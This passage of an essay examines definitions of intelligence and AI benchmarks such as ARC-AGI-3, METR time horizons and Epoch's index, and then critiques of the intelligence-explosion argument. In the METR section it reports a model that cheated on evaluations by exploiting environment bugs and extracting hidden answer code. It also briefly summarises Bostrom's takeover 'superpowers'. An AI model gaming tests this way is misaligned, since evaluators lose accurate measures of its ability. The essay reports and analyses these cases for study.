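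But if coins turn up in the third box more often than elsewhere, starting there finds a coin sooner on average. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that the theorems do not apply to Υ, because it does not weight environments equally. They add that a more general theorem might still limit every agent a computer can run, but they know of no such theorem.

The theorems show that "better in general" means little without some assumption about which worlds are likely, as the choice of reference machine also showed. They do not rule out a machine that outdoes people at everything people care about. They weight all possible worlds equally, and in a world picked at random that way, the past would be no guide to the future and learning would be useless. Nobody lives in such a world. Leike and Hutter proved something similar without equal weights. For any agent and any rival, they construct a computable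 environment that rewards the agent and punishes the rival from the moment their actions differ, so no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. By that standard a person is not more intelligent than a thermostat, so the standard is too strict to be useful to either side.

### Efficiency

Υ does not depend on how much memory, energy or computing time an agent uses. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, few people would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. Other researchers consider efficiency part of intelligence, though they disagree about what an intelligent system should use sparingly.

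In blog posts from 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across domains. Optimising, in his sense, means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. He measured an optimiser's power by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it achieves. If an agent achieves the 64th best of 1,024 possible outcomes, that share is one sixteenth, and its power is −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. Achieving the best outcome would take 10 bits. An intelligent system optimises powerfully with few resources in many domains, including unfamiliar ones.

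The number of bits depends on how one counts the outcomes. If a chess game has three outcomes (win, draw and loss), a win is in the top third and represents about 1.6 bits. If the win is instead compared with the results of playing random legal moves against Kasparov, which would almost never win, it represents far more. Yudkowsky also gave no formula for combining domains or for trading time against memory. If time is one of the resources, a machine that does the same thinking twice as fast is more intelligent, a conclusion Chalmers ruled out by stipulation. Whether faster hardware alone could produce superintelligence therefore depends on which definition is used.

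In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposed the other well-known definition based on efficiency. He defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to new situations. He treats skill as only the output of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or training.

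In simplified form, when two systems reach the same level of skill at a task, each scores in proportion to

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose the difficulty is 0.6 and both systems start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2 and the other needs 0.5, they score 2 and 1, so the first is twice as intelligent on that task. The full measure averages over many tasks and many courses of training. Chollet thinks the measure makes sense only for a stated scope of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with humans when both start with similar built-in knowledge. He designed the ARC puzzles for this comparison.

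Built-in knowledge is hard to quantify. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans and machines* (2022), which is broadly sympathetic to Chollet, gives the example of language. If humans are born with a structure for acquiring language, as some linguists believe, it is unclear how much that structure should count against a child who learns to speak quickly, compared with months of listening. Built-in structure cannot simply be removed, because a learner without any would learn hardly anything. Another proposal, in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), compares the learning efficiency of AI systems on the assumption that data and computing resources are unlimited, so that only the structure of the algorithm differs. This removes the need to account for differences in data and computing resources, but no real system learns under those conditions.

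*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written partly as a dialogue, accepts efficiency in learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all that people mean by the word. Legg and Hutter raise the same problem by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster, but the adult can do more and makes fewer mistakes. Chollet's definition favours the child, while a test that allows no time for learning favours the adult.

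### A chess program, a lookup table and a bacterium

The definitions give different results for three simple systems: the chess program Deep Blue, a lookup table that stores a good response to every situation it might meet, and the bacterium *E. coli*. *E. coli* senses changes in food concentration as it swims, and turns in a random new direction more often when the concentration is falling.

| System | Legg and Hutter | Yudkowsky | Chollet |
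|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Very low | Powerful, but in one domain | Close to zero |
| Lookup table | As high as its responses are good | Low, if memory and construction count | Close to zero |
| Bacterium | Low | Efficient, but in few domains | Close to zero |

Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would have a lower Υ than a crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked and usually repeats the best one. Chess is a complex environment, so it has a tiny weight, and Deep Blue cannot do anything else. Yudkowsky compared Deep Blue to a bee, which builds hives, and a beaver, which builds dams. Neither animal can build the other's structure, but a human can learn to build both. Deep Blue would do poorly on Chollet's measure because its programmers supplied its skill. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess in 2017, would do better, but not very well,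 because it needed tens of millions of practice games.

The definitions differ most sharply in how they rate a lookup table. Leike and Hutter use a version of Υ in which later rewards count for less, and they show that a long enough table of AIXI's first moves can score as close to AIXI as one likes. Such a table is finite and could be stored, even though AIXI itself is impossible to run. On Yudkowsky's definition, the table's rating depends on whether the effort counted includes compiling it, since looking up an answer takes very little. On Chollet's definition, the table consists entirely of priors and never acquires a skill.

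How well the bacterium does depends on the goal it is judged by. It is good at finding sugar and bad at almost everything else a human might test. But Legg and Hutter remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth if success were measured by survival or number of offspring.

### Block's objection to judging by behaviour

All three definitions rely on what a system does, though the two based on efficiency also consider the resources it uses. Some philosophers think that such definitions leave out intelligence itself. The American philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument for this view in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, using the hypothetical example of a lookup table that can hold a conversation.

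Block argues against the idea that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He imagines programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and storing in a machine the ones in which at least one party's replies all make sense. When somebody types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each answer, it searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

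Block rejects the objection that every program only displays the intelligence of its programmers. He argues that a machine with general methods of learning and problem solving would have intelligence of its own, just as children do, regardless of who made them. If his own machine makes a clever pun, however, one of its programmers has already thought of that pun for that same conversation. Block also denies that he is biased in favour of human brains, since he accepts that Martians who thought by quite different methods could be intelligent. He rules out one kind of process but does not require any particular alternative.

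The machine would also be too large to build. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. This is a fair answer to a philosopher who makes that claim, but it has less force against an engineer who wants a definition that works for machines someone could build.

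Such an engineer might add that the system must avoid a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside. The same could be said of Yudkowsky's definition, which counts resources, and of Chollet's, which counts priors and experience, since both exclude the lookup table on grounds other than its answers. Legg and Hutter set no such condition and are willing to call a gigantic table intelligent if it performs well in a wide range of environments. They argue similarly that Υ already reflects understanding if it improves performance, and that understanding is of no practical concern if it makes no measurable difference. The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects Block's conclusion for a different reason in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine does lack intelligence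 but that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows this.

Block's example makes a convincing point about thought, but it does not provide another measure of intelligence. He says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and admits that he cannot say much about what that richness is. He also specifies that he means intelligence in the sense of having thought or reason, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Good and Chalmers need the comparative sense, so their arguments could still hold even if Block is right.

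His machine would also be useless for starting an intelligence explosion, because it can only repeat what whoever compiled its table put there. Barring an astonishing accident, a table of machine designs better than any human could produce would have to come from something that could already produce them. A machine that designed better machines than its builders could would therefore have to work in some other way.

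### Why no definition has won

Researchers still propose new definitions. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence as the ability to generate new examples of a concept from given ones. It derives Legg-Hutter intelligence as the special case in which the concept is the behaviour that earns the most reward. A definition can often include a rival as a special case, but that does not settle which concepts, rewards or tasks should count.

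The everyday meaning of "intelligence" leaves these matters open and varies from one conversation to the next. A teacher who calls a pupil intelligent may mean that she learns quickly, and a patient who says the same of a doctor may mean that he knows a great deal. Neither has decided which environments count or how to penalize the use of memory, but a formal definition has to settle such things. Legg and Hutter define the goal as reward and choose how to weight the environments, but they put no limit on resources. Yudkowsky lets the goals vary and penalizes the use of resources, but does not specify the domains. Chollet restricts the tasks to a human-like range and penalizes reliance on knowledge and practice. Each choice suits some purposes, and ordinary usage is too loose to show that any of them is wrong.

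A defender of the singularity argument can therefore adopt whichever definition seems best, but has to show that a system with more intelligence in that sense would be better at designing machines, which is not guaranteed. A program with vast engineering knowledge but no ability to learn might design excellent computers, yet it would have almost no intelligence by Chollet's definition.

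## What a benchmark score says about a machine's intelligence

To find out whether a machine has reached some level of intelligence, someone has to turn a definition into a test. In 2019, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills and published a set of puzzles with his definition, called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two harder versions as AI systems improved.

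### The ARC puzzles

In the first version, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule, for example "turn the largest shape red", changes the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only very basic knowledge, such as simple geometry and the fact that objects hold together. Chollet wanted to test learning rather than stored skill, so he made every puzzle different to prevent memorisation and gave too few examples for ordinary statistical training. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

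*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, reports that the best of 913 teams in 2020 solved about 20% of the first version's puzzles, with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that didn't reason before answering did badly regardless of size. In 2024 the best competition entries passed 50% by continuing to train their models during the test, and OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also made progress. The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that the winning entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% under limits on computing resources.

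The foundation came to believe that the leading companies' models had learned a shortcut, whether or not anyone intended it. A model can generate puzzles like the public ones, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until it has practised on millions. There was some evidence of this in Google's Gemini 3, whose reasoning on one puzzle referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC's files number the colours this way, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Gemini had evidently been trained on ARC material, but this does not show how much that training contributed to its score.

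The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and is a set of small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to teach the basics. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with how many people need. The best models scored below 1% at launch, though people can solve every game.

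### Astra's two scores

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was slow at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

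A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with the Adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness.

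OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), saying it was puzzled that Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics yet did so badly at puzzle games. Keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use the Standard harness when comparing companies, but the Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, because people do not lose their train of thought after every move. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* relays the complaint that Astra's top score relied on software unavailable to rivals. Rivals may not need it, since Strands Agents claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own open-source harness, though this is a vendor's account of its own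 product.

A nearly perfect score could mean that Astra is intelligent, that the test is poor, or that Chollet's definition is wrong. Astra's efficiency is evidence that it is intelligent. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and calculated, for each level, the median number of moves among those who finished it. With the Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

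But the test measures less than the definition covers. Chollet's formula accounts for built-in knowledge as well as experience, whereas the number of moves reflects only experience within the game, not what Astra learned in training or the computation it does between moves. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Small puzzle games are a narrow sample of those skills, so Astra could master them all without being AGI. Its success doesn't refute the definition either. Only a system that learned everything as efficiently as people do and still seemed to lack intelligence would do that.

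### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them with people on work tasks rather than puzzles. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed experts on a range of software and reasoning tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20% of those that take four hours. Its time horizon is halfway between those times on a logarithmic scale, at √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. A one-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do any job that takes a person an hour. METR noted in 2025 that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's.

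The measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. METR found that human time predicts a model's success well. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for machines than tasks that take 2 minutes. A horizon twice as long therefore does not mean twice the ability. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

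Cheating causes a different problem. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

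| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do, and discarding those attempts leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. The three figures also reflect different ideas of intelligence. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, an agent that gets the reward in an unintended way has succeeded, but someone who wants to know whether Sol can write software would disagree. The suite was also running out of hard tasks. The Decoder notes that only five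 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, says that some abilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

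In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that time horizons greatly overstate what models can do in practice, because researchers choose test tasks that a computer can mark. He relies partly on internal figures from OpenAI, whose *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. A model with a horizon of 11 hours should complete well over half of both. OpenAI's figures are estimates and may be based on a different standard of success, so they aren't strictly comparable with METR's, but the gap supports Naam's view that real work is harder than METR's original tasks.

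### One number from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many tests instead of relying on one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculates it from 41 benchmarks. Few models have taken all of them, and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, so a plain average would reward models for taking easy ones. Epoch uses a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model m on a benchmark b is

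1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

In Epoch's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A score of 80% on ARC-AGI implies a capability of about 152, while the same score on WeirdML implies about 163. A model that scored 80% on both would get a value between the two. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the recorded scores.

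Epoch AI acknowledges that its index defines a model's capability by how well it does on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark's difficulty by how badly capable models do on it. This circularity is not a problem as long as enough models have taken overlapping sets of tests, but it means that the index contains only benchmark scores. The index also assumes that one number is enough to describe each model, which is the same simplification as the general factor in language models. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, where a single number could hide a difference in ability.

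Epoch fixes the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. As with IQ, ratios between scores are meaningless, but within the formula equal differences have a consistent meaning. Ten extra points always multiply a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about 8 (e^2.1). *General capability*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ and objects that these intervals come from modelling assumptions, so ten points at the top may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points lower down. The objection matters because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using the method to detect a sudden acceleration caused by AI doing AI research. The index could detect faster growth in benchmark scores, but the shape of the line on its chart would not by itself show how fast intelligence was growing.

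### Scoring models on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to specify in advance what a machine must be able to do. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as an educated adult's, and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Each of ten domains contributes up to 10% of the score, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

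| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

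The zero for memory storage means neither model could reliably retain new information, such as a shopping list a user had mentioned earlier.

Weighting the domains equally is a choice, made to reward breadth. On the first four domains alone, GPT-5 would score 90%. Speed counts for as much as mathematics, although Chalmers excludes speed from intelligence altogether. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of a plain average because it lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. It proposes averages with an adjustable exponent, where lower exponents penalise weak domains more heavily. For GPT-5's ten scores, an exponent of 1 gives the original 57% and an exponent of ½ gives about 49%. As the exponent approaches 0, the result falls to zero, because in that limit a single score of zero makes the whole average zero.

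*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) considers it a strength that the ten domains came from earlier psychology, since anyone who dropped an inconvenient one after seeing how a system performs would have to revise the definition openly. But it points out that the definition does not say whether a system passes if it performs only when prompted, and does not require the system to transfer its abilities to new conditions. Like IQ, the score also has an upper limit, since a machine that outdid every mathematician would still get no more than 10% for mathematics.

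### Uneven abilities and moving goalposts

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the models' profile as "jagged", and newer models are still uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi writes that a November 2026 successor to Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback was negative.

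People's abilities are uneven too, but in more familiar ways. An employer can reasonably expect someone who has proved a difficult theorem to understand a simple request, because in people these abilities nearly always occur together. With a machine, the employer would have to check. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the unevenness of machines to training. It argues that models reason well in fields where they have enough knowledge and a computer can check the answer, such as coding, and that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge in this way. The claim about human reasoning is too strong, since a doctor reasons better about medicine than about engines. But the explanation of the models' unevenness fits METR's finding that they are weaker at tasks requiring judgment.

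Because machines' performance is uneven, some people still complain that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine passes a test. Hendrycks and colleagues call AGI a "constantly moving goalpost", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize's methods partly support the complaint. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version of the test is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If researchers choose tasks because machines fail at them, machines will at first lag far behind humans on each new test, however capable they have become.

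The critics reply that the tests keep proving narrower than people hoped. Chess looked like a test of general intelligence until Deep Blue won without being able to do anything else, and AI systems may have solved the first ARC puzzles partly through practice on a huge scale. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it can argue that it did not change its mind after Astra's success.

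Replacing a test is reasonable when the definition of intelligence stays the same and there is some evidence against the test other than a machine having passed it. Gemini's use of ARC's colour numbers was evidence of that kind. It is less reasonable to reject every result without saying what result would count as evidence of intelligence. ARC Prize did make one testable prediction, about efficiency, and it was wrong. That should make people somewhat more willing to call Astra intelligent.

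An intelligence explosion requires skill in designing machines, whatever people call that skill, so it does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. ARC Prize is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which are much closer to that skill than learning a puzzle game is.

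## One quantity or many abilities

Although machines' abilities are uneven, the argument for an intelligence explosion mostly treats intelligence as one thing. If the word means one thing in the first premise and another in the second, the conclusion does not follow, even if each premise is true in its own sense. Philosophers call this equivocation. A textbook example is "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark."

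### Three senses of "intelligence" in Bostrom

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought Good's idea to a wide readership in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. James Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, argues that the book equivocates between three senses of "intelligence":

1. the range of human mental abilities, so that an intelligent system can do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do
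2. a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, something like IQ
3. skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end

Bostrom argues that a machine smarter than people would be better than they are at improving AI, because improving AI is one of the mental tasks people do. This inference works if "smarter" covers the whole range of abilities. He then argues that the machine would improve itself, become better at improving itself, and so grow exponentially more intelligent. Fodor thinks this second step works only if intelligence is a single quantity. Something grows exponentially when it increases at a rate proportional to its present size, and a collection of separate skills has no obvious size.

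In the next step of the argument, Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers", including hacking, social manipulation and technology research, which could put the machine beyond anyone's control. Fodor says this step needs the full range of abilities, because skill at planning would not be enough to supply all six. But in a further step, Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips. Fodor finds that believable only of a pure planner. He considers it very unlikely that a machine with every human ability would stay devoted to paperclips, because it would also think about ethics and question its own aims.

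He rates how likely each outcome is under each sense:

| Outcome | Range of abilities | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column makes every outcome likely, which Fodor considers fatal to the argument. He admits that the ratings are subjective, and some are doubtful. A machine with a very high IQ might plausibly lack the superpowers, but it would be odd to say this of a machine with a very large amount of general mental effectiveness. A commenter on his post also points out that people with a deep grasp of literature and moral philosophy have sometimes had terrible aims. Only the first row bears on whether an intelligence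 explosion would happen, since the rest concern how dangerous it would be.

Fodor presents a dilemma. If intelligence is a range of abilities, there may be no single thing that a machine could increase to become better at designing AI. It might have to improve many separate skills in the right proportions. If intelligence is a single quantity, self-reinforcing growth at least makes sense, but a machine could have a lot of it and still be useless at designing AI.

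The dilemma is a good objection to anyone who switches between the two senses without noticing. It is weaker against someone who keeps to the first sense, as Good did. His definition guarantees that the machine is better than people at designing AI, but not that it could improve all the skills that designing AI requires. The argument therefore lacks a premise, which a defender could supply without changing the meaning of "intelligence".

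### Doing a task and getting better at it

The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) criticises the same gap with a different argument. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, he argues that people who expect a singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at it. When he wrote, neural networks had recently become much better at recognising speech and objects in pictures, but this had not made them any better at designing neural networks. Human researchers had made every improvement to the learning method, with difficulty. Walsh adds that people, too, find it far easier to learn a particular task than to become better at learning in general.

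Walsh expected AI to overtake people within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway improvement would follow. He criticized Chalmers's remark that if machine learning produces human-level AI, "we will be able to improve the learning algorithm" soon afterwards. Chalmers was referring there to improvements by human engineers, so Walsh's point that a system may be unable to improve its own algorithm does not answer the remark. It applies much better to the later stage, when machines are supposed to take over the work of improvement.

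Whether a machine could improve itself also depends on the machine. A speech recogniser can't write a program, so it's no surprise that it doesn't improve itself. A language model can write the code for training another language model, but whether it does this well enough to matter is an empirical question. Walsh's distinction does mean that enthusiasts can't conclude, as they often do, that a machine could improve itself because it scores highly on many tasks.

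### When one system is smarter than another

If intelligence is a range of abilities, it is also hard to say which of two systems has more of it. Suppose system A scores 90 at mathematics and 40 at writing, while system B scores 60 and 70. With equal weights, both average 65. If mathematics counts for 60% and writing for 40%, A leads by 70 to 64. If those weights are reversed, B leads by 66 to 60. The ranking depends on the weights, and nothing about A or B determines which weights are right.

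A third system, C, scores 95 and 75. It beats both of the others whatever the weights, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree that C is smarter. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked, a partial order. It doesn't depend on the scale either, so C would still be ahead if the examiners marked mathematics out of 1,000 or bunched the best writers' scores closer together.

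The drawback is that most pairs of systems go unranked when there are many abilities. If ten abilities varied independently, one of two randomly chosen systems would beat the other at all ten in only about one comparison in 512. Positive correlations between abilities, such as those that g summarises in people, make such wins more common. But abilities need not be correlated in the same way in machines.

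*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that any way of combining a machine's abilities into one score is arbitrary, because equally plausible weights could give a very different result. It concludes that without a single scale "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". This is correct, but it leaves open whether particular abilities could grow exponentially, and an explosion in the ability to do science or design weapons would matter even if it weren't called an intelligence explosion.

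The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) goes further, arguing in the online magazine Backchannel that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, yet nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people. Kelly expects AI to produce many kinds of minds that differ from ours without being superior to them. One type he imagines could build a mind greater than itself, but the process would stop there.

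*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on Princeton CITP's technology policy blog, answers the claim about meaning with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is far better than the blogger at all of them, so it makes sense to call the professionals better centre fielders, like system C in the earlier example. One reader objected that everyone knows which skills make a centre fielder, but there is no agreed list for intelligence. The objection is fair, though it would seem to matter little if a machine beat people at everything on every proposed list.

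*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) parodies Kelly's kind of argument by applying it to size. It argues that because a machine might exceed a person in height, volume or weight, and these can be combined in infinitely many ways, "larger than a human" is meaningless and nobody needs to worry about large machines. The parody works because a cargo ship is larger than a person by all three measures.

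Kelly also has a better argument, which the joke doesn't address. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version of the essay on his own site, The Technium, he says that engineers can never optimise every dimension at once. He argues that specialised machines will outperform a general-purpose one, so no single machine will outperform people at everything they do. He compares this with physical work. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

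Machines with the same resources do face such trade-offs, but an AI system can have far more resources than a person. With a thousand times as many, it could divide them equally among a hundred skills and still devote ten times as much to each as a person who devoted everything to one. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) makes a related argument against people who accept that machines could equal humans overall but not that they could surpass them. They have to suppose that whenever machines win at one activity, humans keep the lead at another, which becomes harder to defend as machines win more often. Present machines still have weaknesses, so Kelly could still be right, but the existence of many dimensions of intelligence does not show that he is.

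### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said it does not. In his view, human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

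Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that although people do not play chess perfectly, it is impressive that they invented chess and airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

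Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, set out his side's full case the next year in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say they are not confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither. With limited time and memory, a person can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, even Magnus Carlsen, the world's best chess player, is good at chess only by human standards.

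Both sides could be right, because they mean different things by "general". LeCun and his colleagues judge generality by how many possible tasks a real person can do well, while Hassabis judges it by what a brain-like system could learn with unlimited resources. People are specialists by the first standard but not by the second, and no experiment could settle the disagreement. Neither man seems to have changed his position much since. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Hassabis used the phrase "foothills of the singularity" in a 2026 speech, while LeCun still denied that current AI was intelligent.

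The dispute makes little difference to the argument for an intelligence explosion. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do. Designing AI is surely important, so such a machine could learn to do it better than people can, which is the step Good's argument needs. Their emphasis on learning also partly answers Walsh's objection, but a machine that learns new tasks quickly may still be unable to improve the way it learns.

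According to Chalmers, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a related worry that any measure of intelligence people devised would be so human-centred that it would distort what it was meant to measure. Chalmers answers that such a measure would still capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would be hugely significant. He adds that the argument might also succeed with a less human-centred measure, and that Dennett gives no reason to reject any particular premise. This is a good answer to the charge that the conclusion would be trivial.

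### Improving several abilities at once

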